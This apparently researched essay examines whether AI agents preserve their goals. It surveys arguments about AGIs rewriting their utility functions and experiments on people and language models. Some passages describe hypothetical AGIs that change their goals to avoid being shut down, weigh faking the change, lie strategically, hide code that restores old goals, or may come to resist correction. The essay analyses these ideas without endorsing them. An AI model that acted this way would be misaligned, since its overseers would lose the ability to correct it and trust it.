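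Some goals conflict with intelligence. Bostrom remarks that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take over. The mathematician Olle Häggström has examined further cases of this sort, and in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) he used his objections to show that the usual theory of AI goals is still tentative.

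A machine that wants to be stupid may never change its utility function. It would first have to use its intelligence to prevent anyone from repairing it, and then damage its own ability to reason. The goal could stay in its memory, but the machine could no longer pursue it.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has changed its final goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) recalls the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asking him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental standard, and then to pursue that.

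The same answer would apply to Bostrom's agent, whose wish to be compassionate could count as its real goal all along. This preserves the theory but makes goal stability harder to observe. Someone who had watched the machine make only paperclips for ten years could not know that its goal included a condition for stopping.

### A successor with more patience

An agent can also have reason to change how it weighs the future. Hyperbolic discounting is a formula that psychologists use to describe impatience. It gives a reward A that arrives after D days a present value of

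A/(1 + kD),

where k measures how impatient the agent is. Suppose the paperclip machine discounts in this way, with k at 1, and can have either 100 clips on day 10 or 130 clips on day 11.

| When it judges | 100 clips on day 10 | 130 clips on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/11, or 9.1 | 130/12, or 10.8 | Wait for the 130 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 130/2, or 65 | Take the 100 |

The machine's preferences are coherent on each of these days. But on day 0 it can predict that it will take the 100 clips, which is a mistake by its day 0 preferences. It would therefore choose a successor that discounts differently. The saver did something similar when she locked up her money for two years, though she restricted her later self's options rather than changing its preferences.

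On day 0, the machine's ideal successor would always use the weights the machine gives to each date on day 0. On day 10, this successor would value a clip tomorrow at 11/12 of a clip today, while the machine would value it at half. The successor would therefore wait for the 130 clips. It would also have no reason to change its discounting again, because the weight it gives each date doesn't change as the date approaches.

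Two machines with the same discounting rule can end up with different permanent values if one rewrites itself later than the other. A successor created on day 5 will count a clip on day 11 as worth 6/7, or 86 per cent, of one on day 10. Suppose the later offer is 112 clips instead of 130. The successor from day 0 values it at 102.7 clips on day 10, so it waits. The successor from day 5 values it at only 96, so it takes the 100 clips on day 10.

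### Changing one's values to influence others

Deterrence is one of many ways an agent might gain from letting others see it change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explore these at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) They begin with a story about a paperclip maximiser that has reached roughly human intelligence and whose worried programmers are considering turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but once it was safe it would have no reason to keep the promise, and they would probably realise this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and what its programmers want.

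Some invented numbers show how the machine could expect to make more clips by changing its goal. If it keeps its old goal, it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and would then make a million clips, so it expects 100,000. If it adopts the new goal, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and would then make half a million, so it expects 450,000. In the story, the machine considers pretending to change instead, but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it.

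Miller and his co-authors give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, and expect it to hold mainly when the other two do. An agent that gains utility directly from changing its utility function is an exception. For example, Omohundro's zero-seeking machine would erase its goal even if no other agents existed.

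Promises and threats are the simplest applications. In one example, the agent promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. She doesn't believe the promise, because once she has been nice, giving her the reward would only leave the agent worse off. If the agent makes itself strongly dislike breaking its word, and Alice can see that it has, both can do better.

A good reputation can serve the same purpose, but Miller and colleagues argue that it works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent has less to lose by cheating, because it can make itself trustworthy again. Refusing to rewrite itself could also look suspicious. They compare this to refusing to cast a spell before a business negotiation when everyone knows the spell would force you to tell the truth.

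Complete honesty can leave an agent worse off, however. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if unsure. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If the agent can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The agent then loses 50 on average. If everyone knows that the agent might lie, the attacker learns nothing and always raids, so the agent loses only 20.

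Blackmail gives an agent a reason to change its utility function. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 100 clips unless the machine hands over 30. The machine would rather lose 30 than 100, so it hands them over, and the blackmailer makes the threat because he expects this. If the machine visibly acquires an enormous dislike of giving in, he has nothing to gain by threatening it. By its original utility function, the change saves 30 clips but risks losing 100 if he carries out the threat anyway, so the machine should make the change if it thinks the chance of that is below 30 per cent.

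Blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how the agent would distinguish it from hard bargaining, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays. An agent that hated giving in to any demand would have trouble trading.

An agent could also benefit from its enemies by changing its utility function. For example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could visibly change itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would be a gain by its original utility function.

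### Whether a change of policy would be enough

It may seem that none of these agents needs to change what it wants. Suppose the policy π is best according to the utility function U, and π′ is best according to another function, U′. If switching to U′ leads to a better result according to U, then π′ must do better than π according to U, which contradicts the assumption that π is best. The agent could apparently adopt π′ and keep U.

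Miller and colleagues answer that the best policy according to U can include changing U. They imagine a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions. He threatens to shoot the agent, and then destroy everything it values, unless it adopts the function he demands. The agent can't satisfy him by only changing its behaviour, because he is checking its utility function.

In Häggström's version, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser. If the captive adopts its captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The captive works out that adopting the new goal will lead to more paperclips, so it gives up its desire for them.

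He notes in a footnote that the captive's answer depends on its decision theory. The captive would give in under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects, and under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world. It apparently would not give in under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach. An agent using this theory picks the way of deciding that would have the best results, given that others may have predicted how it decides. If the captor can foresee that the captive will refuse, the captor gains nothing from the threat, so the captive does better by being an agent that refuses.

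The objection is stronger when the other side responds to expected behaviour, as the raider does. If the raider can read the machine's whole program, an instruction to wreck the lorry of anyone who steals clips will deter him just as well as a taste for revenge would. The machine only has to stick to its plan, like the resolute theatre director. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that might adopt an altruistic goal because its decision would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. He writes that it could get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment to act as if it had that goal.

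But even if U is still in its memory, the machine may not have kept it in any important sense. If the machine has bound itself to choose exactly as an agent with U′ would in every situation, anyone who inferred its utility function from its choices would get U′.

A plan differs from a new utility function only if the agent can drop the plan when it stops being useful. This freedom makes a plan more attractive to the agent, but it gives others less reason to trust that the agent will follow it. An agent that can't convincingly bind itself to a plan may therefore still have to change its utility function.

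### How a series of good bargains can go wrong

An agent that has changed its values once will judge the next change by its new values. Miller and colleagues illustrate the danger with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values.

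Suppose war would leave 40 units of each product, while surrender would leave 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. The shared function assigns 40 to war and 50 to surrender, so both allies surrender. The paperclip maximiser's original function assigns 0 to surrender. The maximiser now hates paperclips because it agreed to two changes, each of which was an improvement by the values it had at the time.

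The agent could have avoided this by agreeing to value thumbtacks only along with a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original function. But its ally may then trust it less, because it is still protecting its old goal. An ally also has to worry that the change is temporary, since the agent might have hidden a program that will restore its old function later. Miller and colleagues think that many agents would use resources to prove their changes genuine and to search themselves for anything an earlier self had planted.

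### Competition and convergence

They also argue that competition could lead agents with different goals to almost the same utility function. They imagine many AGIs that have the same technology, compete for the resources they need to survive, and don't coordinate to reduce the competition. In this environment, falling slightly behind is fatal.

Suppose an agent devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents, for instance by valuing loyalty to its allies, and the rest to paperclips or whatever else it originally wanted. If an agent with p at 0.51 attracts better allies than one with p at 0.50, the others have to match it or die. Another agent then moves to 0.52, and p keeps rising towards 1. If one utility function is best for gaining resources in this way, every survivor will end up with something close to it. An agent that began as a paperclip maximiser would probably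 still give paperclips a little weight, because of rules it had included in earlier changes to its utility function.

This argument implies that agents' values would converge, which none of the six steps of Omohundro's argument implies. But they would converge because the agents give up most of their original values to stay alive, which violates goal stability, and not because the agents learn which values are right.

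Miller and colleagues stress that convergence may not happen. This caution is missing from their January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, whose title also makes a broader claim than the published one. In the published version, they dispute a "strong" thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal in any environment. Yudkowsky uses "strong" differently. They accept that each combination is possible in some environment, such as one where the agent is powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

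Agents may not converge on one utility function, because the best one to have may depend on the utility functions of other agents. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can expect a flexible partner to give in, but two such agents get nothing. Suppose two flexible agents split the money equally, and let s be the proportion of agents that insist on $80. On average, an insistent agent gets 80(1 − s) and a flexible one gets 50(1 − s) + 20s. These are equal when s is 0.6. Flexible agents do better above that level and insistent ones do better below it, so competition here would favour a lasting mixture of the two. Each type would average $32, although all of them would get $50 if they were all flexible.

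Convergence could also undermine one of the conditions that produced it. Agents that come to share a goal will find it easier to cooperate, and can then agree to limit p and keep more of their original values. Alternatively, each survivor may mainly want its own survival, in which case the agents would still be rivals even though their utility functions looked alike.

### Keeping preferences that don't fit together

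An agent can have good reasons to give up coherent values or to keep incoherent ones. In an interview, *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk* (2019), Häggström discusses self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems for the theory. Ngo's trolley example, in which a person approves of pulling the lever but not of pushing someone, shows why an agent might keep inconsistent values.

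Suppose she could take a pill that would make her judgements fit a single utility function. Depending on the version, it would make her willing to push people in front of trolleys, make her let more people die rather than pull the lever, or make her think it matters morally whether she uses a lever or her hands. Each of these looks like a mistake to her now, so she can refuse every version for the same kind of reason that Gandhi refuses his pill, which leaves her values stable but incoherent.

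She may lose very little by refusing, just as the fruit shopper loses little if she seldom meets a trader. Bostrom makes the same point about inconsistent beliefs, and adds that leaving them alone saves effort. Miller and colleagues note that becoming more rational can harm an agent if others know about it and treat the agent worse. An agent may also value being irrational for its own sake.

### How common the exceptions are

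In the abstract of his 2008 paper, Omohundro predicted that "almost all systems" will protect their utility functions and that only some exceptional ones will want to modify them. In 2013, he called the exceptions "rare and artificial", but three examples he gave in the same paragraph involve poverty, defeat and punishment, which are not rare or artificial. He suggested that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, that a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed, and that a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison.

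His judgement is more convincing for some exceptions than for others. Nobody is likely to build a machine whose goal is for its own utility function to be zero, and he may be right that storage requirements will seldom matter. But whether an agent would gain by changing to please or frighten others depends less on its design than on how powerful its neighbours are and how much they can see. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could face that choice as easily as one with complicated goals.

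People commonly have goals that refer to themselves, such as becoming more patient, being the kind of person their friends admire, or no longer wanting cigarettes. Häggström thinks people change goals easily partly because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, or whether they have any. They try out different goals until one fits, and other people and their culture can influence which one they settle on. On his view, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know what it wanted, and its goals would be much harder to change.

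Human examples therefore don't show how often artificial agents would change their goals. But proponents of the argument can't dismiss them, since Omohundro cited the self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion, as evidence that intelligent systems will want to improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that many people don't want to improve themselves, and that they should count against his claim if the people who do count for it. By the same standard, people who want their own values to change should count as evidence against the argument.

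Designers might also create such goals on purpose. Someone who wanted a compassionate system but couldn't define compassion well enough to program it directly might give the system the goal of becoming compassionate. If the system succeeded, it would not keep the values it started with.

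## What has been observed in people and in language models

Psychologists and economists have come close to testing step 5 of Omohundro's argument by showing people that their choices conflict and letting them choose again. Researchers have since asked similar questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

### People who read arguments about an axiom

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave two hypothetical choices between lotteries to the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders. Savage's answers conflicted in much the same way as the theatre director's preferences about grants, so they broke a principle of his own theory. He thought it over, changed his answers, and later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the first answers were reasonable and the principle was wrong.

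In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put this dispute to 29 people. Each person faced choices like Savage's, read an argument against the way they had chosen, and chose again. Those who had followed the principle read Allais's case for breaking it, and the others read Savage's case for following it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) note in *When Choices Are Mistakes* that few people revised their choices. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

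The sample was small and no money was at stake, but a repeat with 147 people and real payments gave much the same result. Before reading an argument, 60 people broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did. Many people changed their minds, but in both directions. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. At first the two possible ways of breaking the principle were about equally common, but by the end 50 of the 61 people who broke it did so in the way Allais had defended.

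These people knew that their choices conflicted with the principle and had a chance to reconsider, but as a group they did not become more coherent. This fits Katja Grace's doubt about whether seeing an inconsistency makes an agent more likely to repair it.

### People who broke rules they had accepted

Savage already accepted the principle he violated, which may be why he called his answers an error. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that try to separate mistakes from deliberate violations, and describes two approaches. In one, experimenters confront people directly, as Slovic and Tversky did. In the other, which Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced, experimenters first explain the axioms in the abstract and ask people whether they accept them.

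Nielsen and Rehbeck ran their main experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first part, participants saw rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether each rule would determine their choices. For example, a participant who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C if she had accepted transitivity, and would otherwise choose between A and C herself. These decisions could affect what participants earned.

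Each of the six rules also had an opposite. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, gave C rather than A to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to detect people who would accept anything an experimenter offered. Participants accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent.

In the second part, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked these choices because similar ones had produced violations before. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance. Wanting to follow a rule evidently did little to make people follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't ask participants to predict their choices, but if people had expected to follow the rules they accepted, their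 self-models were badly wrong.

In the last part, participants saw each conflict on a screen, with their choices beside the rule. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. The table shows what they did, as percentages of all conflicts. In the remaining conflicts, they did both or made new choices that still broke the rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
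|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option one didn't pick doesn't change the choice | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Take the lottery with better odds of beating any given prize | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Replacing a part that both lotteries share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Make the same choice when it comes up again | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
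| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices by changing only one of them, they kept the rule and changed their choices almost four times in five. In similar conflicts involving the opposite rules, they dropped the rule and kept their choices 64 per cent of the time.

The transitivity row is closest to the fruit shopper's case. People who had accepted transitivity and then chose in a cycle usually broke the cycle, although no trader was taking their money. This supports step 5, but they apparently did so to follow the rule rather than to avoid the loss described in step 4.

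Participants were much less willing to repair violations of independence, the axiom that Allais rejected. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the three rules with the most unresolved conflicts all involve mixing lotteries, but they can't tell whether people wanted to break these rules or just found them hard to follow.

Tiredness probably explains some of the unresolved conflicts. People left 31 per cent unresolved the first time they had to reconcile a given rule and 40 per cent the last time, which could be chance. But in another version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is very unlikely to be chance. Omohundro's proviso about the effort of repair may apply here, since even a few clicks may be too much for a tired student.

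A follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence and its opposite. When people broke independence after accepting it, they changed their choices in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. The figures for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31 and 22 per cent. So the participants who revised their choices may have been sticking to whichever rule they had accepted, rather than recognising the merits of independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity partly to people choosing less carefully online.

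The online participants also took a ten-question test of cognitive reflection, on which people do badly if they give the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought favoured the axiom, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that it is only a correlation. One possible explanation is that the lower scorers found the choices more difficult and were glad to have a rule that settled them.

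In both versions, the researchers found the conflict, matched it to the rule and explained it, all of which a reflective agent would have to do for itself. The laboratory sessions took about an hour, so they also don't show whether the new preferences would have lasted a week.

### Whether a language model's answers fit a utility function

Experimenters can ask a language model thousands of questions without tiring it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models to look for utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and one about an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

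A model may answer the same question differently on another occasion. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

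P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.2 and a kayak 0.7, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives Φ(0.5), so the model should choose the horse about 69 per cent of the time. No set of average utilities would fit the fruit shopper's circular preferences.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

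Mazeika and colleagues also studied gambles, for example by comparing a model's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing with the average of its utilities for the two outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to estimate the chances itself, as with the winner of a future election. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

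These tests measure agreement across many questions, and the results are hard to explain as random answering. But a consistent ranking may not reflect what the model cares about. A program that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, as long as it had a rule for ties. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the models' rankings aren't this superficial. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, the utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling and punctuation, reworded them, or relabelled the options. The researchers could also predict utilities from a model's internal activations, more accurately in larger models.

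The procedure is a weaker test of completeness. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives a 50 per cent preference, so a habit unrelated to the outcomes looks like indifference. Larger models gave more decisive answers across versions of the same question, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of completeness. But a model that couldn't compare Thornley's egg and album would still have to answer "A" or "B". Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option could distinguish a gap from indifference.

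The results also don't show that self-knowledge made the models coherent. Nobody showed the models their conflicts or let them repair them, and unlike the small networks that learned to predict their own activations, the models had no extra training in self-modelling. The larger models were already more consistent when the researchers first questioned them, so their consistency probably came from training. That is compatible with Omohundro's argument, but it doesn't test steps 1 to 5.

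One result suggests that a model can have consistent preferences without knowing what they are. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They say that the same model, when asked directly, may deny valuing one country's people above another's. If it described its own choices wrongly, it would have trouble noticing when they conflict with its principles.

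The larger models' utilities were also more alike, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this convergence comes from overlapping training data. Two people who have read the same books may likewise agree about a lot without having reasoned their way there. To test whether reflection produces convergence, researchers would need models that start with different values and then reflect on those values.

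### Consistent today and different tomorrow

A model can rank outcomes consistently at any one time and still have preferences that change predictably as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months, to find the amount at which each model switched. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a preference between two future rewards can reverse as the earlier one gets closer. The fit was better in more capable models, although the researchers left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

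If these answers reflected lasting preferences, the more capable models, like that machine, would have a reason to choose successors that discount differently. However, the researchers asked about all the delays at once and didn't check months later whether a model's answers had changed. The models may also have learned from human writing to answer as people do.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

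Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers, which shows what a model usually prefers but hides how much its answers vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) focuses on that variation. It tests a 2023 suggestion by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal, which is roughly the opposite of what Omohundro expected.

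The paper splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to be wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers. The paper calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It illustrates the split with multiple-choice questions, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model makes many attempts.

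| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 31 per cent |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100 per cent |

The first and last models have the same total error but would cause different kinds of trouble. A powerful system like the first would reliably pursue the wrong thing, as a paperclip maximiser does. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures like the last model's to industrial accidents.

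In an artificial test environment, the paper found that variance came to make up most of the error as models grew larger. This can happen even if larger models are less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, while a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Variance makes up half of the small model's error and 80 per cent of the large one's, even though the large model has less variance and much less error overall. A rising share shows only that systematic error shrinks faster than random error as models grow.

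Incoherence in this sense also differs from breaking the axioms. The first fruit shopper breaks transitivity, but her answers have no variance because she gives the same one every time. The shopper with three moods is consistent within each mood but varies between them. A model could resemble either shopper.

*The Hot Mess of AI* and *Utility Engineering* can therefore both be right. A model might have a steady average ranking of kayaks and horses and still fail unpredictably at hard tasks. The steady ranking makes it more reasonable to describe the model with a utility function, but the unpredictable failures make that function less useful for predicting what will go wrong. Error-incoherence measures agreement across repeated attempts at the same task, so it doesn't require a model to know anything about itself, and it doesn't show what a model would do if it learned that it was inconsistent.

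### Models shown their own preference cycles

In an earlier experiment, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues did show models their inconsistencies (*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, 2024). They used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now several generations out of date, and the card game Dominion, in which players acquire cards to build a deck. For a given state of the game, they showed a model pairs of cards from a set of six and asked which card in each pair it would rather have. They then searched its answers for cycles, showed it each cycle, and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle.

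The researchers repeated this with 50 random sets of cards and six versions of the question. Three versions asked whether the model wanted to keep the cycle and three asked whether it wanted to remove it, so a model that answered yes to everything would contradict itself. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove every cycle it was shown, whichever version of the question was used.

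To check that the cycles weren't due to ignorance of the game, the researchers tested the models on four pairs of cards in which one card is strictly better. GPT-4 chose the better card in all 100 trials for each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo did the same for three pairs and chose the better card in 89 of 100 trials for the fourth.

GPT-4's answers match the prediction in step 5, but the setting made them easy to give. Dominion has a clear objective, and cards matter only because they help a player win. A cycle in preferences among cards is almost certainly a mistake about how to win, so removing it needn't mean giving up anything the model values. The shopper who likes three fruits for their own sake has a harder problem. GPT-4 was also trained on human writing, some of which presumably describes circular preferences as irrational, and it may have been repeating that view.

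The model also only had to say it wanted the change. Lucassen and colleagues didn't repeat the card questions afterwards to see whether its choices had become consistent. Their experiment measured whether the model's choices agreed across questions and what it said about choices that didn't. As in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, the researchers found the conflicts, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could find them using a self-model.

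### Noticing when a plan has stopped working

Lucassen and colleagues were interested in cycles because they worried that a model's good behaviour might depend on goals it had never examined. A model that can't revise its plans may keep such a goal by default. But long tasks require dropping approaches that aren't working, and a model that gets better at this might also start to reconsider the goals those approaches serve. If it found one it wouldn't choose on reflection, its behaviour could suddenly change.

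To look for early signs of this ability, the researchers asked the two models to solve quadratic equations by factoring first and using the quadratic formula only if necessary. They chose equations that factoring wouldn't solve. Every 50 characters or so, they took the working up to that point and asked the model whether it should try a different approach. They compared these answers with the point where the model had actually changed method.

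With GPT-4, recommendations to switch became noticeably more common just before it switched. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. Of these studies, this one came closest to testing self-modelling, because the model had to judge its own unfinished work and its judgement partly matched what it went on to do. But the model was reading a written record of its reasoning and choosing between two ways of solving an equation, which is very different from an agent inspecting its values.

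The answers also varied quite a lot with the wording of the question. No wording was clearly better in the researchers' checks, so they picked one arbitrarily. In a further test, models had to work out by trial and error which of three levers gave the highest reward. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the GPT-4 variants was consistently best, and no model reliably settled on the right lever.

Lucassen and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary. They offer two interpretations of why GPT-4 had fewer cycles. More capable models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, although nobody has yet described such a set. Or they may be on the way to resisting correction, but the resistance would appear only once almost all of their inconsistencies are gone. The study tested only two models on one card game, which isn't enough to tell which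 interpretation is right.

### Whether models accept and keep new values

GPT-4 agreed to remove its cycles, but an agent that follows step 6 should object to changes that go against what it values. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking about futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. If a model gives saving a child a utility of 3, a horse 1.2 and a kayak 0.7, then coming to prefer the kayak to the child would be a reversal with a severity of 2.3, and coming to prefer the kayak to the horse would be one with a severity of 0.5. The researchers added descriptions of such reversals to their list of outcomes and measured the model's utility for each.

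They then calculated the correlation between this utility and the severity of the reversal. A lower correlation means that the model is less willing to accept large changes to its values, compared with small ones. The correlation was lower in larger models, as one would expect from the story of Gandhi and the pill. Together with the Dominion results, this suggests that more capable models may welcome repairs to their preferences but oppose reversals.

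However, a future in which an AI prefers a kayak to a child's life sounds bad whichever AI it is, so a model that has learned to rate bad futures low might give this one a low utility whether or not the values are its own. An experimenter could test this explanation by describing the same reversal in a different model. Mazeika and colleagues also stress that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

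They also tested whether the models' preferences stayed stable over a long text. They placed the preference questions inside unrelated records of software repairs and compared the answers with those to the same questions asked alone. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes in much the same way in both settings. The researchers also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points as more of the technical material appeared, and found little change.

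This is useful evidence against the idea that a model's stated preferences disappear once it has something else to think about. But the test was mild, because software records contain no argument for wanting anything different. The models were also answering questions rather than pursuing a goal, and an agent could keep giving the same answers about kayaks while losing track of its task.

The models could not rewrite themselves between questions, so any stability they showed didn't depend on efforts to preserve their goals. Their developers, however, can change them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to give the answers that a simulated assembly of American citizens would give. They built the assembly from census data, with a language model playing each citizen. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it hadn't covered. The researchers didn't need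 the model's agreement, so even if the model had rated such changes very low, that preference would not have protected its values.
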